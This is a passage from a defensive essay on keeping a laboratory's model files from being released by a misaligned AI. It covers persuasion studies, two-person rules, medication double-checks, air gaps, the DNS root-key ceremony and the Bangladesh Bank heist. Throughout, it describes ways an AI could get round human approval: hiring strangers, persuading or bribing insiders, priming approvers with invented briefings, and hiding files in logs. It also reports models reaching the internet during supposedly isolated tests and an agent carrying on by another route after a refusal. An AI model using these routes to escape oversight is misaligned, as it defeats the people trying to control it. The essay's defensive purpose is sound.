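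These examples are legal and fairly trivial. The laptop farms are better evidence of what people will do for a distant employer they hardly know. According to prosecutors, Chapman's involvement began in 2020 with a LinkedIn message asking her to be the American face of a company. Fortune reports that she charged the North Koreans $176,850 in total, or less than $600 for each company they deceived. An AI could send the same messages and, if it had money, make the same payments.

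An AI can hire strangers to collect a parcel, plug in a device or pose as someone nobody at the office has met, so they are a serious threat to enrolment. But the operator at the file server would turn them away. To pass that check, the AI would need the head of security herself, or the operator, to act for it.

### Persuading an insider

Criminals already recruit insiders. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that attackers had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer records. The staff had legitimate access, so stronger logins would not have kept them out. An AI might try bribery too, or it could persuade insiders without paying them. Several experiments have measured how well language models persuade.

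In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people.

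Schoenegger and colleagues tested something closer to compliance in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz for money while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried by text chat to steer them to a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Participants went along with the AI about 68% of the time and with the humans about 60%. The AI also did better when arguing for a wrong answer.

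The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, more than personalising its arguments did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

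It is hard to know how well these results apply to the head of security. She might be easier to persuade than the participants were, because current models are much stronger than the ones in these experiments, and an AI that works with her every day would have far more information about her than GPT-4 had about its opponents. But she would also have more reason to refuse, because releasing a model's files against the rules could get her fired and imprisoned, while participants risked very little by changing an opinion or a quiz answer.

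However, the AI may not need her to break any rules. It could persuade her that the release is a good idea, and she would then turn up in person and sincerely approve it. The last of these experiments suggests a partial defence, which is to have somebody check the AI's factual claims against sources it doesn't control before she decides.

### Robots

A robot could perform a physical step without a human accomplice. Breckenridge and colleagues set this possibility aside in their proofs, but pressing a button takes very little dexterity. A motorised finger for operating light switches costs around $30. Getting such a machine to the token is harder, so an approver who keeps the token in her pocket is much safer than one who leaves it plugged in on a desk near a robot arm.

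General-purpose robots have become easier to buy. In July 2025, the Chinese company Unitree announced a humanoid robot priced from $5,900, and in October 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household model called NEO. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a human operator was controlling it remotely, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge. Robots do better at narrow, repeated jobs. Figure, an American manufacturer, said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory.

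Those results are a year old, and a laboratory shouldn't count on robots staying clumsy. It should first consider the robots it already has. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over several Unitree models. An AI that controlled a delivery or cleaning robot in the building could act physically behind the locked doors, although the robot couldn't pass for the head of security in a face-to-face meeting. A laboratory can reduce this risk simply by keeping robots out of the room with the file server.

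### Is presence still worth requiring?

A sceptic could argue that these routes make it worthless to require presence, because people are cheap to hire and open to persuasion, and the North Korean schemes got into hundreds of companies. The usual reply is that using people or robots leaves witnesses, takes time and doesn't scale the way software does, so an AI that can send a million emails in an afternoon still can't hold a million in-person meetings.

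The laptop farms support both sides. A few helpers hosted laptops from hundreds of employers for years, so physical help scaled better than the reply suggests. But each helper needed a house full of machines and a way to get paid, and could testify about the others. Courts have sent many of them to prison. This record is biased, though, because it leaves out the helpers who were never caught.

An AI's chance of passing a check that requires a person to be there depends largely on whether anyone will do or it must be a particular person. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of recruiting each person it approaches. If any stranger will do, approaching 1,000 people makes success almost certain. If only three people can approve the release, approaching each of them once gives the AI about a 3% chance.

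Three people provide less protection if the AI can keep trying to persuade them. If it approaches each of them once a month for three years, it makes 108 attempts. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If half of those who refuse report the approach, and the laboratory shuts the AI down after the first report, the AI's chance falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but the example suggests that a laboratory gains a great deal from making odd requests easy to report. The benefit shrinks if the AI persuades people so gradually that nobody notices an approach to report.

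Witnesses also have to notice the problem in time. The FBI photographed Chapman's labelled laptops in 2023, about three years after the LinkedIn message and after the employers had paid the wages. A model's files could be released in an afternoon. If nobody can reverse the release, the useful witness is someone who is there beforehand and can stop it. An operator at the file server could do this if they know the head of security, ask her what she is approving and have the authority to refuse.

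## Do human approvers notice what is wrong, and does a second one help?

The operator's question helps only if the head of security has noticed what is wrong with the request. She could be the right person with the right token and still approve a transfer to Company B because the paperwork looked like last month's. Organisations often add a second approver to catch such mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often each approver misses a bad request and whether they miss the same ones.

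### How often one person catches a bad request

Some of the best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. How people respond to requests they ought to refuse is more revealing.

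Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they handled permission requests. About 17% of those who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

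Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this decline as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue could explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why relatively fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, may have contributed. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a head of security would catch a theft, though it does give good reason not to assume that she usually would.

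Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action individually. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money or deleting something. The rule-setters saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Not every approval was necessarily an oversight, since some participants may have been happy for the agent to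 do the extra work.

Outside experiments, many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

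Refusing a request may not stop the AI either. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The same study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so a laboratory shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that its staff trust the AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a request may not contain the information needed to judge the action. It also cites earlier work that found people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

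The head of security has an advantage over these users because she seldom has to approve the release of a model. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But the difference suggests that they read occasional, substantial requests more closely than frequent, small ones.

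### What the nuclear two-person rule requires

The best-known safeguard against one person's failings comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present in "no-lone zones" around weapons and their critical parts. It is a violation for anyone to be alone with an opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering occurs.

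Each member of the team must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and act at once to stop it. By that standard, an assistant who couldn't tell a routine release from a theft would not count as a second approver, even if they watched the head of security press her token.

The rules also limit who can pair with whom. The guard who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with somebody inside it, nor can two people who have only interim certification form one together. The people who store the tamper seals can't install them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), nobody with access to information about bypassing a weapon's safeguards can be on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. The closest equivalent at a laboratory is the engineer who maintains the approval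 system, and that engineer should not also be an approver.

The layout of American missile silos enforces the two-person rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. Splitting a code between two people also prevents either from acting alone, because each has only half of it. Hardware tokens don't provide this protection automatically, because one person can press both if they end up in the same drawer.

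If two particular people must both approve a request, nothing can happen when one of them is ill. A quorum avoids this by accepting any two approvals from a larger group, such as five, but it gives an AI more people to try. Suppose each approver independently misses 5% of bad requests. The chance that two named approvers both miss one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the AI can put the request to all five and needs any two to agree, the chance of approval rises to 2.3%. Requiring three of the five brings it down to about 0.1%. Another solution is to let a single refusal block the request until somebody has investigated, so that the AI can't move on to a more compliant approver.

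### When both approvers make the same mistake

All of these figures assume that the approvers' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that a fifth of each person's misses come from a cause that strikes both at once. The chance that both miss a bad request is then:

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0100 + 0.0016 = 1.16%

The first term covers shared misses. The second covers the cases in which each person misses the request for a separate reason. The total is more than four times the 0.25% for independent approvers, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. That is also why adding a third person helps so little:

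| Approvers | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth would bring two approvers down to 0.70%, which is better than adding a third.

Anthropic's experiment shows that errors can overlap even between a person and a program. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the program's, but they caught only six. The commands that the program missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that the program stopped alone.

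Two human approvers at a laboratory could easily share far more than a fifth of their errors. The most likely reason is that both read a briefing written by the same AI. If the AI invents a contract, and the briefing says that Company A has signed it and the lawyers have reviewed it, both approvers will probably agree to the release, and reading the briefing more carefully won't help. The Bybit signers had the same problem because they relied on a shared web page. Approvers can also share errors because they had the same training, or because the second one sees that the first has already signed.

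The formula uses a fixed shared fraction, which is reasonable for accidents but not for an AI that chooses what to ask and how to word it. Such an AI could look for requests that both approvers tend to misjudge. It could also tell each approver that the other has already checked the details.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested this idea more than anyone else, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

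Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Double checks required by policy made no significant difference to the number or potential severity of errors, although each took 6.4 minutes on average. Because so few were independent, this is strong evidence about primed checks but almost none about independent ones. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, but the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

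There is little good earlier research on double-checking. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking policy. Across the studies that measured adherence, nurses followed the policy for 52% to 97% of doses. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one.

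The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, thought this too pessimistic. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that all seven studies that compared errors found fewer with double-checking, and that the two good studies among them used independent checks.

The disagreement depends partly on a single trial, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient and researchers planted two errors. Nurses who had to double-check caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for those checking alone, and the wrong drug 100% of the time, compared with 54%. The differences are large, but the trial was too small to rule out chance with much confidence, and the two groups handled different drugs. Together with the evidence from the children's hospital, the trial suggests that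 a truly independent check probably helps, while the kind nurses usually perform may not.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk was low. Training combined with visual reminders improved compliance, as did barcode systems that recorded the checks, though few studies had tested these measures well. A recorded check can still be superficial. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

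The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends using double checks sparingly, for the most dangerous medicines, and having each person check separately without knowing the other's result. A laboratory could do the same when it releases a model. If the head of security hands her colleague the form and says "This is the Company A release we discussed", she primes him to expect that release when he reads the form.

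### Could more people make things less safe?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a stronger criticism of adding people after the September 2001 attacks, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** an added part can bring down the whole system. A spare aircraft engine protects against engine failure, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the thieves.
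- **Social shirking:** people do less when they believe that others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel safer take more risks.

Even if only 1% of recruits would help thieves, a force of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but questioned how much. His paper *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed that Sagan's illustration of shirking depended on an arbitrary assumption. Sagan started with a guard who is 75% effective and assumed that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers it by 15% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job under each assumption, if the guards otherwise succeed or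 fail independently.

| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Neither assumption comes from data, and Bunn recommended using mock attacks to find out what happens. But the dispute matters much less for two approvers than for six guards, because the second person helps in both columns. Shirking still removes much of the benefit, since two guards who didn't shirk at all would reach 94%.

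*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking made it worse still. Overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to a traitor. In the model, the organisation hires more guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them, so the result is more a warning about careless expansion than a prediction.

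Bunn also pointed out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, which makes a lone traitor less dangerous. This suggests a way to apply Sagan's argument to approvals. An extra guard with a key can let thieves in without help, but an extra approver whose signature is required on top of the first can't release anything alone, so adding her creates no new way to get a bad request approved. Enlarging the group from which any two may approve does create new ways, because more pairs could be deceived or bribed. Shirking is a danger under either approval rule, since each approver may sign on the assumption that the other has read the request.

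A 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee shows how a whole guard force can fail to respond. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and set off several alarms. They hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons before anyone came. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

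### Collusion and coercion

Two people can also collude. Many nuclear facilities plan for only one insider, yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Threats can also force honest employees to act together. In 2004, the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open. Thieves dressed as policemen went to two managers' homes, took their families hostage and forced both men to help them steal £26 million. The two-person rule made the crime harder, because the thieves had to coerce two families instead of one, but didn't prevent it.

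An AI could get past two approvers who aren't conspiring by deceiving one and bribing the other. A laboratory can make this harder by drawing the second approver at random from a qualified group shortly before the decision, using dice or another method that the AI can't influence. If the AI has won over one person in a group of ten, it has a 10% chance of getting that person. The laboratory should not redraw after a refusal, or the AI could keep asking until that person was drawn.

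### Making two approvals independent

The most important step is to give the approvers separate evidence. The head of security could read the signed contract in a paper file, while the second approver talks in person to the colleague who negotiated it. Neither should rely on a summary by the AI requesting the release. Each should also record a decision before learning the other's, for example by writing it on a card, with both cards turned over at the same time.

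They need separate signing devices too, each with its own trusted display. Ideally the devices come from different makers and use different signature schemes, so that one flaw doesn't defeat both.

The second approver should not report to the first, or to whoever wants the release to go ahead. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. An employee who depends on the head of security for a promotion may similarly hesitate. Someone from another department would be a better choice, provided they know enough to recognise a bad release.

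Finally, the laboratory should regularly submit test requests that the approvers should refuse, and ensure that approving one has no real effect. Tests keep people from getting used to requests that are always fine. They can also show whether the approvers make the same errors. If each approver misses five tests out of 100 and they have two misses in common, they are probably relying on the same faulty evidence or habits.

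Tests are less useful for proving that a pair of approvers is very reliable. If the two approvers never both miss the same request in 100 tests, their true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.16% would take about 260 tests without a joint miss, far more than the number of real releases in a year.

The approvers mustn't know when a test is coming. In 2004, the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had cheated on its security exercises for years. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and some guards disabled the sensors that recorded when they had been shot. The contractor had earned "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. At a laboratory, the AI mustn't know either, because it could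 warn the approvers or behave well only during tests. People should therefore write the test requests on a machine the AI can't read.

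## What does taking a step off the network achieve?

People usually call a machine that the AI can't read "offline", but they use that word for three different arrangements, only one of which is an air gap.

### Three meanings of "offline"

In the weakest arrangement, only software separates the computer from the network. The computer still has a cable or radio link to other machines, but programs along the way block most of the traffic. Firewalls work like this, and so do sandboxes, the walled-off environments in which laboratories run code they don't trust. The barrier holds only while those programs are configured correctly and neither they nor the services they allow through have a flaw that the AI can exploit.

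A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in one direction only. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so software can't reverse the flow, even if it is misconfigured. The receiver also can't send a request for lost data, as it would on an ordinary connection, so the sender has to repeat the data or add redundant information in case some of it gets lost.

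If the diode points into the room that holds the model's files, staff can send in updates but can't monitor the machine from outside. If it points outwards, they can read the logs, but an AI that writes to the logs could hide the model's files in them. Staff could make that hard by using a very slow link. At 1,000 bytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 32 years to leave, but the link could still carry 86 megabytes of alarms and log entries a day. A slow link wouldn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which could be sent in less than a second.

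With no connection at all, a person has to carry everything in or out. This arrangement depends on people not plugging in a cable or leaving a phone in the room. But an inspector can check it by following the cables and looking for radios, without understanding any software.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Network closed by software | Programs and their settings | A flaw, a wrong setting or a weak service that the rules allow |
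| Data diode | The hardware, for direction only | Harmful data travelling in the permitted direction, or a second link |
| No connection | Distance, and the people with access | Someone who connects it, or carries something across |

In practice, the terms overlap. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's cyber security agency, describes "cross domain solutions", which control the data that passes between networks, as a way to link isolated systems, "such as across an air gap". A system linked this way is no longer air-gapped in the strict sense. Some of these products contain diodes and others filter data in software, so a buyer should ask what data can cross and what enforces the limit.

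### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests that were meant to be isolated. Both companies had relied on software to isolate the network.

Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own case in July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got internet access. All three involved an outside evaluator's test environment, where someone had left a connection open by mistake. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access. Reading those instructions would not reveal that the network was open, whereas a cable that should not be there is at least visible.

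Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The company paused its outside cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger sandboxes, and added software that ends a task if the model tries to get out. Outside evaluators should now verify the isolation before every evaluation and, by default, allow no outside connection except the one to the model. They should also tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, instead of saying that it *cannot*. That instruction still applies if a wrong setting leaves the internet reachable, though it constrains only a model that obeys it.

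After its models reached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI also added layers of network controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as designed so that no single compromised program or service opens a route to the internet. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reported that OpenAI had slowed its testing and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After a further incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

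In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* went further and announced offline training environments, in which models practise on a large stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. But OpenAI considers full physical isolation infeasible for now because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments, according to 程's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026). When OpenAI had its strongest models test the new boundaries, they found weaknesses in nearly all of its remaining outside connections. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes it can't guarantee the barriers will hold against more capable models. So both companies now have much better versions of the first arrangement, but neither has announced a move to the third.

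Several outside experts think that isn't enough. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. Sidhu reasons that an agent will look for a flaw in each layer to reach the next. Adding layers gives the agent more work, but dedicated machines with no link to anything else leave it no next layer to reach. Accenture sells security advice, but the argument is sound regardless of Sidhu's credentials.

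The main objection to a sealed test is that a dangerous model could look harmless if the test leaves out the systems an attacker would use. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the evaluator whose misconfigurations let models reach the internet. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he argues that measuring what a model can do requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in its own tests for this reason, and some of the agents acted against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its tests.

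Using stored web pages answers part of Lahav's objection, since a model can practise searching them without reaching anyone. Deciding where to put the model is harder. Under Anthropic's rule, the test environment stays linked to the model because the model runs on Anthropic's computers. Cutting that link would mean either sending the model's files to the evaluator, which creates another copy that could be stolen, or bringing the evaluator to a sealed room at the laboratory. The second option seems practical for a test lasting a few weeks, but it is much less practical for training, which needs thousands of chips and constant attention.

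A laboratory that can't work behind an air gap permanently can still prepare to disconnect in an emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate systems. The agency had already told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to run isolated for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. Ukrainian engineers had to improvise when they isolated substations by hand during Russia's attacks on the electricity grid in 2015 and 2016. Disconnecting in an emergency can't bring back anything that has already left the network.

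### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented example of a step that people have kept off the network for years is the signing ceremony for the internet's root key. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered an answer, and each level authenticates the keys of the level below. The root key-signing key is at the top. IANA, run by the non-profit ICANN, has kept it since the root was first signed in 2010.

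The root key is used only to sign the shorter-lived keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the root's everyday data, so IANA needs it only about four times a year. IANA keeps copies in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has two safes behind several locked doors. One contains a laptop with no hard disk or battery and the hardware security modules, which are similar to security tokens but larger. The other contains locked boxes of smart cards that activate the modules.

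| Role | What the person does or controls |
|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Leads the script and types the commands |
| Internal witness | Records the time of each step and any departure from the script |
| Two safe controllers | Each opens one of the safes |
| Crypto officers, seven for each site | Each holds the key to a box of smart cards |
| Outside witnesses | Watch in the room or on a live video stream |

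The crypto officers come from the wider internet community rather than ICANN's staff, and a quorum of three is enough to activate a module. A typical ceremony goes as follows:

1. The controllers open the safes, and the officers unlock their boxes. The participants compare the numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the record from the last ceremony.
2. The administrator starts the laptop from a disc and checks the disc's numerical fingerprint.
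3. Three officers' cards activate the module.
4. The administrator plugs in a USB drive with the keys that Verisign wants signed. A Verisign representative reads out the file's fingerprint, turned into a list of words, and the others compare it with the laptop's screen.
5. The module signs the keys, and the administrator copies the signatures to a USB drive.
6. The equipment goes into new numbered bags and back into the safes.

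An AI that swapped the file on its way to the ceremony would be caught at the fourth step, because the words would not match. The comparison would not catch an AI that had altered the file on Verisign's computers before anyone took the fingerprint. The ceremony makes the signing trustworthy, but the participants still rely on others to supply the correct file.

An offline step can also fail for mundane reasons. IANA had planned a ceremony in El Segundo for 12 February 2020, but the day before, staff couldn't open one of the safes, so the ceremony took place four days late. No website went offline, because each ceremony prepares signatures for the following quarter and there were still weeks to spare.

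The pandemic then kept the crypto officers from travelling. For the ceremony in April 2020, four of them sent the keys to their boxes to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys in one session to put off the next one. ICANN calls this remote-only attendance. Face-to-face ceremonies returned in 2022, according to slides from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators. The arrangement was a sensible response to the emergency, but it gave one organisation the keys of independent officers. The officers also had to rely on a video feed, which a capable AI could fake. A laboratory that copies the ceremony should decide in advance what to do when people can't travel, or its residual control could end up depending on video too.

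Changing the root key takes years. The first change was in October 2018. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the modules were nearing the end of their life, and made another in 2024. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) set out a plan to publish that key in the root in January 2025 and start signing with it in October 2026. Computers that check signatures must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it automatically, and by July 2026 more than 95% of those reporting had accepted the 2024 key. Slides from DNS-OARC, a research group for operators of the system, give January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

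Such a long handover is fine for planned maintenance but would be far too slow if an AI broke the algorithm. The new key would also be vulnerable, because it uses the same algorithm as the old one (APNIC, *Rolling the root key*, 2026).

### Paper as a check on software

The ceremony's witnesses can see everything except what the laptop's software is doing. In principle, altered software could sign one file while displaying the fingerprint of another. ICANN publishes the software so that outsiders can rebuild the disc and compare it, but someone still has to read the code well enough to find any flaws.

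Election researchers have looked for a way to avoid relying on voting software to be correct. Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system "software-independent" if a software fault, even one that nobody finds, can't change the result without leaving evidence. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) develops the idea and describes a stronger form, in which officials can also recover the right result without holding a new vote. Paper ballots can meet the stronger definition even if a computer counts them, because the voter has marked or checked each one and people can count them again.

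Auditors can check an election result without recounting every ballot. Suppose a computer reports that Candidate A beat Candidate B with 55% of the vote. Auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.1 for each ballot for A and by 0.9 for each ballot for B, and confirm the result if the score reaches 20. When the reported share is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, whether thousands or millions of people voted.

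If the race was really a tie, each draw is equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting sum by 20. The auditors therefore have at most a 5% chance of confirming a false result, and less if B actually won by a clear margin. If the score stays low, they count every ballot by hand.

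A laboratory can also check its electronic records against paper, but it can't rely on a random sample as an election audit does. Changing an election result usually requires changing many votes, whereas an AI could hide a release by changing one of 10,000 log entries. Comparing 300 random entries with a paper copy would have a 3% chance of finding that change, so staff would have to compare every entry about a release. An election audit can finish before the winner takes office, but nobody can recall a copied model, so staff would have to finish checking before the files leave.

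### The printer at Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh's central bank had a paper record of its transfers, but the record failed when the bank needed it. In February 2016, thieves used the bank's access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, to try to steal nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million.

A printer at the bank normally printed confirmations of SWIFT transactions overnight. On the morning of Friday, 5 February, Zubair Bin Huda, a joint director, found the tray empty and couldn't print the messages manually. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he said in a police complaint quoted by Financial Advisor. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh. The Star's *Software, printer problems delayed discovery of Bangladesh heist* (2016) reports that one official asked for a repair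 before going home, but other employees decided to leave the repair until the next day.

When staff finally got messages to print, they found queries from the New York Fed about suspicious payments. Insurance Journal (2016), drawing on Huda's complaint, dates this to 6 February and mentions queries about 46 payment orders, while The Star dates it to 8 February.

Fortune (2016) reported that researchers at the security firm BAE found the thieves' software had interfered with the printouts, deleted records of transfers and altered balances. SecurityWeek explains that the thieves could tamper with the printouts because the confirmations reached the printer through the system they had compromised. The printouts were therefore only another view of that system's records. A paper ballot is better evidence because the voter checks it before any computer counts it.

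Bloomberg's *Empty Printer Tray Among Missed Cues Cited in Bangladesh Hack* reports that investigators later asked an employee why he hadn't read the confirmations on the monitor when the printer stopped. Reading them there might not have helped, because the thieves were also tampering with the database behind the screen. The useful evidence came from New York, where another institution kept its own records on its own computers.

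The bank's empty printer tray did show that something was wrong, but nobody had to act on it. A laboratory could do better by connecting its file server to a printer with a dedicated cable and keeping the AI off that server. The server could number every line and print at least one an hour, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing number or an hour without a printed line would reveal a problem. Most importantly, a missing printout should stop further releases until somebody has found out why. If staff can carry on without the paper, an AI could get around the check just by making the printer seem unreliable.

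### What still crosses a gap

Even a machine with no network connection needs software updates. Each update could introduce something harmful, particularly if the laboratory's AI helped to write it. Two teams can build the update separately from the same source code and compare the fingerprints of their builds, which would expose tampering during the build but not a flaw that the AI had written into the source code. Never updating the machine avoids this problem but preserves every old flaw, so the best choice is probably a machine that does very little and rarely needs changing.

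Removable media can carry attacks too. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not on the internet. It most likely arrived on a USB drive. Write-once discs are safer than drives that go back and forth, because a disc that only travels inwards can't carry anything out.

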